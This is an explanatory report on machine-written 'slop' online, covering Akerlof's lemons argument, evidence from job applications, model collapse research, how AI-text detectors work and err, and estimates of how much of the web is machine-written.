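The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His example was used cars, where bad ones are called "lemons" in American slang, and *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) restates the argument. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a lemon $4,000, and owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000. If one car in five is a lemon, buyers will pay the average value of $8,800, and good cars stay on sale. If two in five are lemons,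 the average is $7,600, so the owners of good cars withdraw. Buyers realize that only lemons are left, and the price drops to $4,000.

Reading takes up people's time more than their money. If machine-written pages make up a growing share of what readers find, readers may spend less time on every unfamiliar page, including the good ones. Writers who put in effort then get too little in return and stop, even though nobody's writing has got worse.

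Text differs from cars in ways that weaken the argument. A reader can abandon a bad article after two sentences, whereas the buyer of a lemon is stuck with it. Many readers also return to the same writers or newspapers for years, so they aren't judging each article as if a stranger wrote it. Many people who answer questions on forums are unpaid, so a fall in income can't drive them away, though a lack of human replies might.

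Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, worked out mathematically when good work survives. Writers choose between good work, which costs them effort, and poor work, which doesn't, and earn the same per view for both. Readers either take items at random or pay a search cost *c* to pick out the good ones. Selective reading can last only if

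*m* × *σ* × (1 − *σ*) × (*b*_H − *b*_L) > *c*

Here *m* is the number of items, *σ* is the fraction of them that a reader has time for, and *b*_H and *b*_L are the benefits of reading a good and a poor item. In one example there are 20 items, readers have time for half, the difference in benefit is 1 and the search cost is 10. The left side is 5, so readers gain too little from being selective, and good work disappears because it brings no extra reward. With a difference of 3 and a search cost of 2, the left side is 15, and good and poor work can exist side by side. When poor work becomes more common, readers become more selective, which makes good work worth producing again.

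In Chujyo and colleagues' model, paying writers more per view won't save good work if readers don't find it worthwhile to look for it. But the model assumes that every writer publishes one item per period, which leaves out the volume that makes slop a problem. Slop would matter in the model if it made good work harder to find. Improvements in machine prose could also matter, because they narrow the gap in quality between machine text and good work and so give readers less reason to search.

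The best evidence on how easily produced writing affects trust comes from job applications. A tailored application used to help employers identify able workers, because tailoring took effort and able workers found it easier. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price, usually between $30 and $250. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal matched the job. Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

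Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written proposals. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out once they had to compete on price, just as good cars leave the market in Akerlof's model. Average wages fell 5%, but the total value to workers and employers fell only 1%. The simulation treats writing as useless, so its figures describe an extreme case rather than what has happened since ChatGPT.

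Employers can look for other evidence of ability. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared workers who got access to an AI cover-letter tool with those who didn't. The tool made letters more tailored, and the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. Employers turned to workers' job histories instead. This is some evidence against a complete collapse, but Galdin and Silbert estimated that visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the site explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Both studies used data from the same company, so they are weak evidence about other markets.

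*Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, particularly those of weaker applicants, but mostly in standardized passages that had little influence on interview invitations. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more. Buyers in Akerlof's market can't reward quality this way because they can't recognize a good car. The economist Bo Cowgill, interviewed for Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that making writing easier can blur or sharpen the difference between more and less able people, depending on the conditions. One plausible condition is whether more able people also benefit most from the tools.

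If online text is a market for lemons, good writers should lose readers or give up even though their work is as good as before, and readers should avoid unfamiliar human writers as well as machines. Loyalty to known writers, or higher prices for demonstrably human writing, would count against the theory. The evidence from novels fits only partly. Books with no detected AI text made up 63% of titles and 73% of the best-selling 5%, so buyers weren't choosing at random even without labels. Human authors' falling revenue fits Akerlof's argument, but it also fits ordinary competition from more books. Data on which authors stopped publishing would help separate the two explanations.

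### The moderator's queue

Even someone who can recognize slop has to spend time doing it. A hypothetical forum gets 100 posts a day, and two volunteer moderators each spend an hour a day checking them. At a minute per post, they can check 120. Ten members then start adding 20 machine-written posts a day each. At ten seconds per post, the ten members together spend 33 minutes a day producing posts that take 200 minutes to judge. The forum now gets 300 posts a day, and the moderators can still check only 120. If the forum holds posts until a moderator approves them, the queue grows by 180 a day and after a week contains more than ten days' work. If it publishes everything immediately, most posts are never checked.

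In this example the moderators could look at the behaviour of the ten accounts, as Solaiman and colleagues recommended, though that fails if 200 different people each add one post. The forum could also use a language model to check posts. OpenAI's September rates for gpt-5.6-luna are $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, so reading a post costs a sixth as much as generating it. That solves the problem when moderators need to know whether a post is off-topic or abusive, but it doesn't help much when they need to know whether someone really took the medicine they are reviewing.

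Galdin told the Tuck School of Business, in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that employers on Freelancer.com get around 60 applications within a few minutes. Spending a minute on each would take an hour, for a job that may pay $30.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, describe a more sweeping version of this problem, which they take from Ferrara's "Generative AI Paradox". If checking evidence takes far more effort than faking it, people will rationally distrust all digital evidence, including what is genuine. Loth and colleagues don't measure how much effort either takes. The argument also assumes that people check each item separately, but someone who has found a newspaper reliable doesn't need to verify every article in it. Readers can't rely on a track record in this way with strangers' posts, so forums and review sites are more vulnerable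 than established publishers.

Longer moderation queues, limits on who can post and moderator resignations would all be evidence that checking is the bottleneck, especially if they appeared soon after machine-written posts increased. If forums received much more machine-written text and still removed bad posts as quickly as before, the imbalance between writing and checking would matter less than the arithmetic suggests.

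### Repetition that looks like agreement

In 2019 Zelikman worried that fake posts would make a fringe opinion seem popular. Loth and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus" and warn that it can extend beyond single posts to fake personas maintained for months and networks of fake news outlets that cite each other. A reader who finds the same claim in five places may take it as five separate reasons to believe it, even if one person produced all five with one model.

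Readers' limited attention protects them less from comments than from articles. Somebody who publishes a false article has to find readers for it, but somebody who adds thirty comments to a popular thread already has them. At 60 tokens per comment, gpt-5.6-luna would write all thirty for about a fifth of a cent. The accounts to post them from would cost more, so a site that makes accounts expensive by verifying that users are real people could stop this without recognizing machine-written text.

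Repetition can also happen without a plan. If many people ask similar models the same question and post the answers, the answers will tend to agree, and readers may mistake them for the independent opinions of people who know the subject. Banning coordinated accounts wouldn't prevent this, because the people posting aren't working together.

These mechanisms depend on readers treating the number of voices as evidence. An experiment could test this by adding machine-written comments to a thread and asking readers what most people think. The argument would gain support if their estimates moved toward the added comments and stayed there after the readers had looked elsewhere. It would be much weaker if readers got their idea of public opinion mainly from friends or polls. Loth and colleagues base their concern about false consensus on surveys of experts, which show that specialists worry about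 it but don't measure how strong the effect is.

### Models trained on their own output

Slop might also damage the language models that produce it, since developers train them largely on text from the web. Sam Altman said in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day, roughly a thousandth of the words people produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) examines what happens when later models are trained on machine-written text.

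Shumailov and colleagues took a small language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a replacement for the whole dataset, passage by passage. They trained the next version on this replacement, had it write another, and repeated the process. Perplexity (lower is better) rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. They call this degradation model collapse.

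When each model learns only from the previous model's text, rare phrases tend to disappear first. If a phrase occurs once in 5,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences has about an 82% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on that sample won't learn the phrase, so it can't pass it on to later models in the chain. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in simple statistical models this loss continues until all variety is gone.

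The result depends heavily on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round, performance got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of handling the data, using small models trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Errors rose with each generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the starting stories, so the experiment shows the effect of keeping the original data, rather than human text in particular.

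They also proved why for linear models, which are simpler. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, the *i*th generation adds only 1/*i*² as much, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. In their experiments, however, a model trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse when data accumulated, and its pictures lost details such as glasses.

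*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this, but it defines collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues meant that errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues compared a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, and counted a lasting disadvantage as collapse. They proved that collapse in this sense generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing, and *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can be enough to stop a model from improving. A model can be permanently worse than it would have been with clean data without getting worse each generation.

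Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case they describe, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another called the same graph evidence against collapse because the rise had stopped. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions unlikely because the existing internet remains available after a model is trained, and developers keep their old data and filter the new. Schaeffer also worked on the experiments with children's stories, so this isn't an independent assessment of them. Later theory agrees on the main point, though. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.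 *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) shows that giving enough weight to newly collected real data also prevents collapse.

Models have kept improving while machine-written text has piled up on the web, which is strong evidence against the catastrophic version. It is weaker evidence about rare material, because average performance can improve while coverage of unusual subjects gets worse. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of this loss, and say it often falls hardest on minority groups. To detect it, researchers would have to test successive models on subjects such as small dialects and obscure local history, and separate the effect of synthetic data from developers' other choices about what to train on.

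## How machine-written text is detected and counted

To test any of these arguments, researchers need to know how much online text comes from language models, but most of that text is unlabeled. They therefore run detectors over a large sample of pages and correct for the detectors' mistakes. Using this method, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

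The study drew its pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. The sample had 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, the earliest from January 2019, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The study ran one detector on every page and a second on pages containing English. Pages from before 2022 showed how often the detectors flagged human writing by mistake, and collections of known machine text showed how much they missed. The results were weighted to correct for deliberately oversampling heavily linked sites.

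### What detectors measure

Pangram, a commercial detector that many of these studies use, is a neural network trained to distinguish human from machine-written text using examples of known origin. Its developers also search for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it further on those. Version 3.1 divides a text into sections and gives each one a score from 0 to 1 and one of four labels, from human-written to AI-generated (Pangram, 2026). The company also publishes a smaller model, Open Pangram, which researchers can run on their own computers.

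*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes Binoculars, a detector built from two existing language models that needs no examples of machine text to learn from. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model rates a text. Models write by choosing likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity when another model scores it. But perplexity also depends on the subject. When GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the passage had higher perplexity than the average human text, because few texts mention both capybaras and astrophysics, and a detector has no access to the request that produced the passage.

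Binoculars therefore estimates how improbable a machine's own word choices would be in the same context. One model reads the passage and calculates its log-perplexity, the average improbability of its words on a logarithmic scale. Then that model and a second one predict the next word at every position, and the program calculates the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other. The score is the log-perplexity divided by the cross-perplexity, and a score below about 0.9 counts as machine-written. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, so its cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0. Binoculars correctly flagged the passage because its words, though improbable, were less so than a machine's typical choices in that context.

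Fast-DetectGPT compares the wording of a text with other wordings a model might have produced. Its predecessor, DetectGPT, made many slightly reworded copies of a text and checked whether the changes lowered its probability. They usually do for machine text, because its wording is already highly probable, but scoring all the copies is slow, as *FIBER* (2026) explains. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) skips the copies and compares each word with its alternatives. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the probability a model gives to the next word after "President" is 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". A text that consistently uses likely words like these scores higher than one that consistently uses unlikely ones.

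To get the score, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the actual words, subtracts the average total for the alternatives, and divides by the alternatives' standard deviation. If a passage totals −180, and the alternatives average −210 with a standard deviation of 12, the score is 30/12, or 2.5. The program flags the passage if the score is above the chosen threshold.

Until recently, chatbots were poor at judging whether a machine had written a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models a single text and a fixed set of instructions, without web access, and found that the best now match the detector Pangram. These models can also explain their verdicts, which Pangram can't.

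Every detection method requires choosing a threshold. A stricter threshold wrongly flags less human writing but misses more machine-written text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* counts a page as showing signs of AI if Open Pangram scores it at 0.2 or more. Pew chose that value because it brought the results close to those of Pangram's commercial model.

### Current error rates

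The research institute Epoch AI tested the detectors available in June 2026 in one of the more careful independent studies. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 established authors had published before 2022, and had three leading models write 297 passages from simple prompts. Its results appear below with those of Desai and colleagues, who used 24 existing collections of texts, and Visokay and colleagues, who took their human text from old web pages.

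| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 3% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Open Pangram | 4.5% | 28% |
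| Visokay and colleagues | Binoculars | 3.0% | 27% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since each team used different texts, but the commercial detectors clearly do much better than the free ones. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human and 200 machine texts without a mistake. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, found near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors flagged up to 78% of human text as machine-written. Pangram itself reports that its latest major version wrongly flags about one in 24,000 human texts and misses 0.34% of machine texts (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

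Large studies still use the free detectors because the paid ones are expensive. Pangram 4.1 costs five cents per 100 words, or $376 for a thousand documents of the average length in Desai and colleagues' collection. At that rate, checking 5.1 million pages would cost about $1.9 million. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol does the same check for $27 per thousand documents, or roughly $140,000 for all 5.1 million pages, so future counts may well use general-purpose models instead.

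### Where detectors fail

Short texts contain too little evidence for detectors to classify them reliably. Pangram 3.1 needs at least 75 words, and Open Pangram at least 50. Binoculars flagged 6.9% of old English-language pages with 500 to 900 characters, but only 1.3% of those with 1,800 or more. Most forum comments and product reviews are too short to check individually. Visokay and colleagues' method scores a page containing many of them as one document, which doesn't show whether a machine wrote any particular comment or review.

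Detectors are also much weaker in languages other than English. On one multilingual collection, Open Pangram caught 36% of non-English machine text, Binoculars 15%, and the commercial Pangram 4 71%. More than half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample are in languages that none of their test collections cover. Pages that mix English with another language cause false alarms. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of these from before 2022, when almost none can have been machine-written. Pangram also reported slightly more false alarms in version 3.3 on human text that had gone through Google Translate.

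Human text that a model has edited is the hardest case, partly because people disagree about what to count. Desai and colleagues count any text that a model has revised as machine prose, though in the most lightly edited version of one of their collections the model changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only if the changes exceed a threshold, so they didn't score it on these texts. Even the best model they tested, Claude Fable 5.2, was right about 81% of the time when a model had written up or revised a person's ideas, compared with 96.5% when a model had supplied both the ideas and the prose.

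*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests that AI editing is harder to recognize by style than AI writing. Some words are still signs of editing, such as "notably", which appeared 27 times as often in edited text as in human text. Results also depend heavily on the detector. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) introduced a collection of essays and scientific texts that volunteers wrote with language models, and found that no detector was best across all datasets and definitions of AI text. On the co-written texts, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Two studies of the web could therefore report very different shares of AI text without either making a calculation error. Looser definitions of AI text also produce more false alarms. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026),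 GPTZero's false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI.

Trained classifiers learn from older models, so new ones are a recurring problem. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, reported better detection of text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the previous version had been missing some of it. Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved that as machine and human text become statistically alike, even the best possible detector approaches guessing. The chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one is at most ½ + *d* − *d*²/2, where *d* measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If *d* is 0.2, the limit is 68%, compared with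 50% for guessing.

Models writing in their default style are evidently far from that limit, but they get closer when users ask for a different style. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, and the three detectors then missed 10% to 18% of the results. For scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%. A content farm has little reason to prompt models this way unless search engines or advertisers start using detectors to reject its pages.

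Detectors can mistake formulaic human writing for machine-written text. Masrour and colleagues warn that Pangram is more prone to false alarms on bullet-point lists, technical manuals, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations. In their tests, it wrongly flagged 0.49% of poems and 0.01% of long creative prose. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram scores rose with the share of academic vocabulary and long words, with correlations of about 0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

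The best-known failure of this kind concerned people writing in a second language. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays in that collection. This is encouraging, but the essays have been public for years, so developers could have trained on them.

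### Correcting the flagged share

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it leaves alone. Flagged pages are a mixture of machine-written pages that the detector caught and human pages that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

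Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied it to scientific papers. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 10% of pages, the true share of machine-written pages is 0.08/0.88, or about 9.1%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, that is about 91 machine-written pages. The detector would catch about 82 of them and wrongly flag about 18 of the other 909, for a total of 100 flagged pages.

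The correction matters most when machine text is rare. If the same detector flags 2.5% of pages, the true share is only about 0.6%, and four out of five flags are wrong. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) made the same point about a competitor with a false-alarm rate of 9%. Small errors in specificity also matter, since a 10% flag rate means a true share of about 5.9% if specificity is 0.95, but 9.1% if it is 0.98.

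Sensitivity matters more for languages other than English. With a specificity of 0.98 and Open Pangram's non-English sensitivity of 0.36, if 10% of pages were flagged, the true share would be about 23%. If the detector caught 71% of machine text, as Pangram 4 did, the true share would be about 12%. Estimates are therefore much less certain for non-English pages than for English ones. Visokay and colleagues also had to leave out a test collection that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data. Including it would have raised the apparent sensitivity for fully AI-generated English text from 0.73 to 0.90 and lowered their estimates by about a fifth.

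They went beyond the formula and estimated the error rates and the true share together, with separate false-alarm rates for different languages, page lengths and kinds of site. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a detector that flags machine and human text equally often. For Binoculars on real web pages, estimates of this figure ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, so the detector contributed almost nothing and the 24% depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. Their margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, reflects uncertainty in the error rates within their model. It doesn't cover the chance that the model is wrong, for instance if web pages differ from the test collections in ways the model leaves out.

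### Old text as a control

Researchers can measure a detector's specificity, the share of human-written pages it correctly leaves unflagged, on web pages from before 2022. Language models were too little used then to have written much of the web, so nearly every flag on those pages is a false alarm. Researchers can't do the same with current pages because nobody knows whether a person or a model wrote most of them.

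Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. At that threshold, it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022. The false alarms clustered within sites, so features shared by pages on the same site were probably part of the cause. To check whether early machine text could explain the flags, they ran the far more accurate Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages, including 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, neither among the 1,593.

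Using the same free detector, Open Pangram, Pew found a false-alarm rate of only about 1% on old pages. Pew drew a simple random sample of English pages, whereas Visokay and colleagues included extra pages from the most heavily linked sites, where the detector produced the most false alarms. Different thresholds may also explain some of the gap. Researchers have to measure the false-alarm rate on the kind of text they intend to count. Elazar and Antoniak did this with computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. One of their methods uses the adjectives in a group of papers to estimate what share of the group is machine-written. It wrongly estimated that language models wrote 13.1% of review articles and 1.9% of other papers. Pangram flagged none of these papers.

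The control doesn't measure how much machine text a detector misses. It also assumes that human writing hasn't changed, but people who read a lot of chatbot prose may pick up some of its habits. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, compared with 0.01% of their older human texts. They couldn't tell whether these were false alarms or articles by newer models that Pangram had missed. Visokay and colleagues allowed for some drift by letting the error rates in their calculations change once after 2021, but the data aren't enough to determine how large the change was.

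### Stock, flow and exposure

Two accurate counts can differ widely if they measure different things. For example, a site might have 1,000 pages, of which 300 are new. Suppose machines wrote 105 of the new pages and none of the old ones, and those 105 pages get 2% of the site's visits. The machine-written share is then 35% of new pages (flow), 10.5% of all pages (stock) and 2% of visits (exposure).

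The AI-written share of all pages on a site (the stock) can keep rising after the share among new pages (the flow) has levelled off. Suppose a site has 1,000 pages, 105 of them AI-written, and adds another 300 with the flow steady at 35%. The stock rises from 10.5% to about 16%, or 210 out of 1,300 pages. A report that AI writing has levelled off and a report that it is still spreading can therefore both be right.

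Researchers need different data to measure the stock of machine-written text (its share of existing pages), its flow (its share of new pages) and people's exposure to it (its share of what they read). The 24% is a stock. Measuring flow requires publication dates, which Pew found on only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages aren't a random subset. The Next Web (2026) noted that most people quoted Pew's flow of more than a third, although its stock was about a tenth. Measuring exposure requires records of visits, which few outsiders have. Visokay and colleagues suggest a substitute based on PageRank, which estimates how much time a person clicking links at random would spend on each site. Over their whole period, the most central sites accounted for about 4% of the pages but 30% of this person's time. Real readers mostly follow search results, feeds and habit, so PageRank measures a site's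 prominence better than its readership.

Common Crawl also covers only pages that its software can reach, which leaves out apps, pages behind a login and sites that block it, including many of the big social networks. None of these web-wide figures measure what people see in those places.

### What a flag can't show, and who does the counting

Detectors can't show whether a text is poor, false or unwanted. Elazar and Antoniak note that they also can't tell a paper that a model wrote from one that a researcher polished with a model's help, perhaps because English was the researcher's second language. Desai and colleagues' models could often judge whether a person or a machine had supplied a text's ideas, but that doesn't show whether the ideas are good. The measured share of machine-written text is therefore an upper limit on the share of AI slop only if detectors catch nearly all machine-written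 text, and even then it doesn't show how much of that text is slop.

The statistical corrections can show that about 18 of 100 flagged pages are mistakes, but not which 18, so they don't help with individual texts. In October 2026 the organizers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the detector's result could not settle the matter.

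Some of the most widely quoted counts come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* is the source of the claim that machines write half of new articles. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps clients get found in search engines and AI answers, and GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* describes the work as a partnership between the two companies. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite counted an article as primarily AI-generated if detectors attributed most of its text to AI writing or AI assistance. Axios also reports Graphite's argument that AI content is often as good as human writing or better, a view that suits a marketing agency but may well be true.

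Graphite tested Surfer, a different detector that it had used for an earlier count. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Surfer flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as machine-written and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Surfer probably misses a larger share of machine-written articles on the web, because content farms use many models and some edit the output.

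Detector companies profit when people worry about machine text and trust detectors. The Decoder reports that Pangram's annual revenue grew 35-fold in a year. Pangram gave free credits to Visokay and colleagues and to Elazar and Antoniak, and one of its employees worked on Desai and colleagues' tests. Visokay and colleagues say the company didn't direct their research or see the paper before its release. Epoch AI's results give some independent support for Pangram's low error rates, but only on passages of about 500 words in three kinds of writing.

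## Counts of machine-written text on the open web

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web in 2025 and 2026 run from 9% to 50%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The highest estimate is for newly published articles, and the lowest are for newspapers and for all English pages, old and new.

### New articles and new sites

Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. Each had at least 100 words and carried "article" markup, a label publishers put in a page's code to show search engines what kind of page it is. Graphite ran three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) on every article and averaged the results. The share of primarily AI-generated articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the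 first quarter of 2026.

The detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles dated before ChatGPT. That is high for Pangram, whose latest version flagged almost none of Visokay and colleagues' old pages. Graphite's old articles came from a March 2026 crawl, so publishers may have rewritten some of them with AI before then or given newer articles an old date. The detectors may be more accurate than Graphite's test suggests.

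The number of machine-written articles could double while their share stayed at half, if the number of human-written articles also doubled. The sample may also lean towards AI text, because publishers who want search traffic have the most reason to add article markup. Axios pointed out that some paywalled sites, presumably full of human writing, block Common Crawl. How edited text is counted makes little difference here, since Pangram found AI-assisted passages in only 1.9% of the articles and GPTZero classed 6.4% as mixed.

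Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used a different archive, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they drew up to 10,000 web addresses that the archive had just saved for the first time, at most one per site. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran Pangram on the longest paragraph. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-assisted text rose from about zero before ChatGPT to about 35% by mid-2025.

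Under the one-page rule, a content farm with 50,000 articles counts the same as a small business's home page. The 35% is therefore closer to the share of new sites that use AI than to the share of new text that AI wrote. It may also be slightly low, because old pages that the archive finds late count as new.

Pew Research Center also found a 35% share, among pages in a July 2026 crawl that are dated after ChatGPT's release. The match is partly a coincidence, because Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for pages from mid-2025, while Pew's is an average over more than three and a half years, including early 2023, when there was little AI text. Unless the share has since fallen, it must be well above 35% among the newest pages in Pew's sample.

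Newspapers use AI much less. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning they contained both human-written and AI-generated passages. Pangram staff worked on the audit. As a check, Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles. GPTZero's classification matched Pangram's for 98% of the articles Pangram had classified as human-written and 78% of those it had classified as AI-generated.

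The share of newspaper articles containing AI text varies with the paper's owner and circulation. Pangram found AI text in 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 81% of the weather reports at Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI for them, and 68% of science and technology stories at Boone Newsmedia, but under 1% of articles at the Hearst papers. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, it found AI text in 0.7% of news articles and 4.5% of opinion pieces, many of them by senators, chief executives and other guests.

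Readers seldom know when a newspaper article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues checked by hand 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it.

### All pages, old and new

Visokay and colleagues' 24% estimate for August 2026 covers pages of every age. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

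Their statistical model still attributes between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages in 2019 to AI, depending on how well linked the site was. Hardly any web text in 2019 came from language models, so the estimate probably still includes some false positives. The 21.7-point increase since December 2021 is therefore more reliable than the estimated level.

A more serious uncertainty is how the detectors' error rates have changed. Visokay and colleagues assumed that they changed only once, after 2021. Nearly all of the many variations they tried on their calculation gave between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a pilot on a small part of the data, they let the false-alarm rate drift gradually instead. The estimate for the end of the period then ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and the data fitted both versions about equally well.

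Pew Research Center's work makes the low end of that range less likely. Pew drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT and 10% of pages from July 2026. Pew then ran the commercial Pangram 3.3, which flagged very few of the old pages, on 62,370 pages from seven crawls, and the share it flagged rose in much the same way. Changes in Open Pangram's false alarm rate can't explain that second rise, although the same company makes both detectors and they may share weaknesses.

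Counting words and punctuation provides a check that doesn't rely on a detector. Among dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, and sentences like "it's not just X, it's Y" from 0.9 to 2.4. People pick up such habits from one another and from chatbots, but a doubling within three years would be remarkably fast if machines weren't writing much of the text.

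The table sets the counts side by side.

| Count | What it covers | Period | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | One page from each newly archived English site | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Russell and colleagues | New articles in US newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9% |
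| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, in any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |

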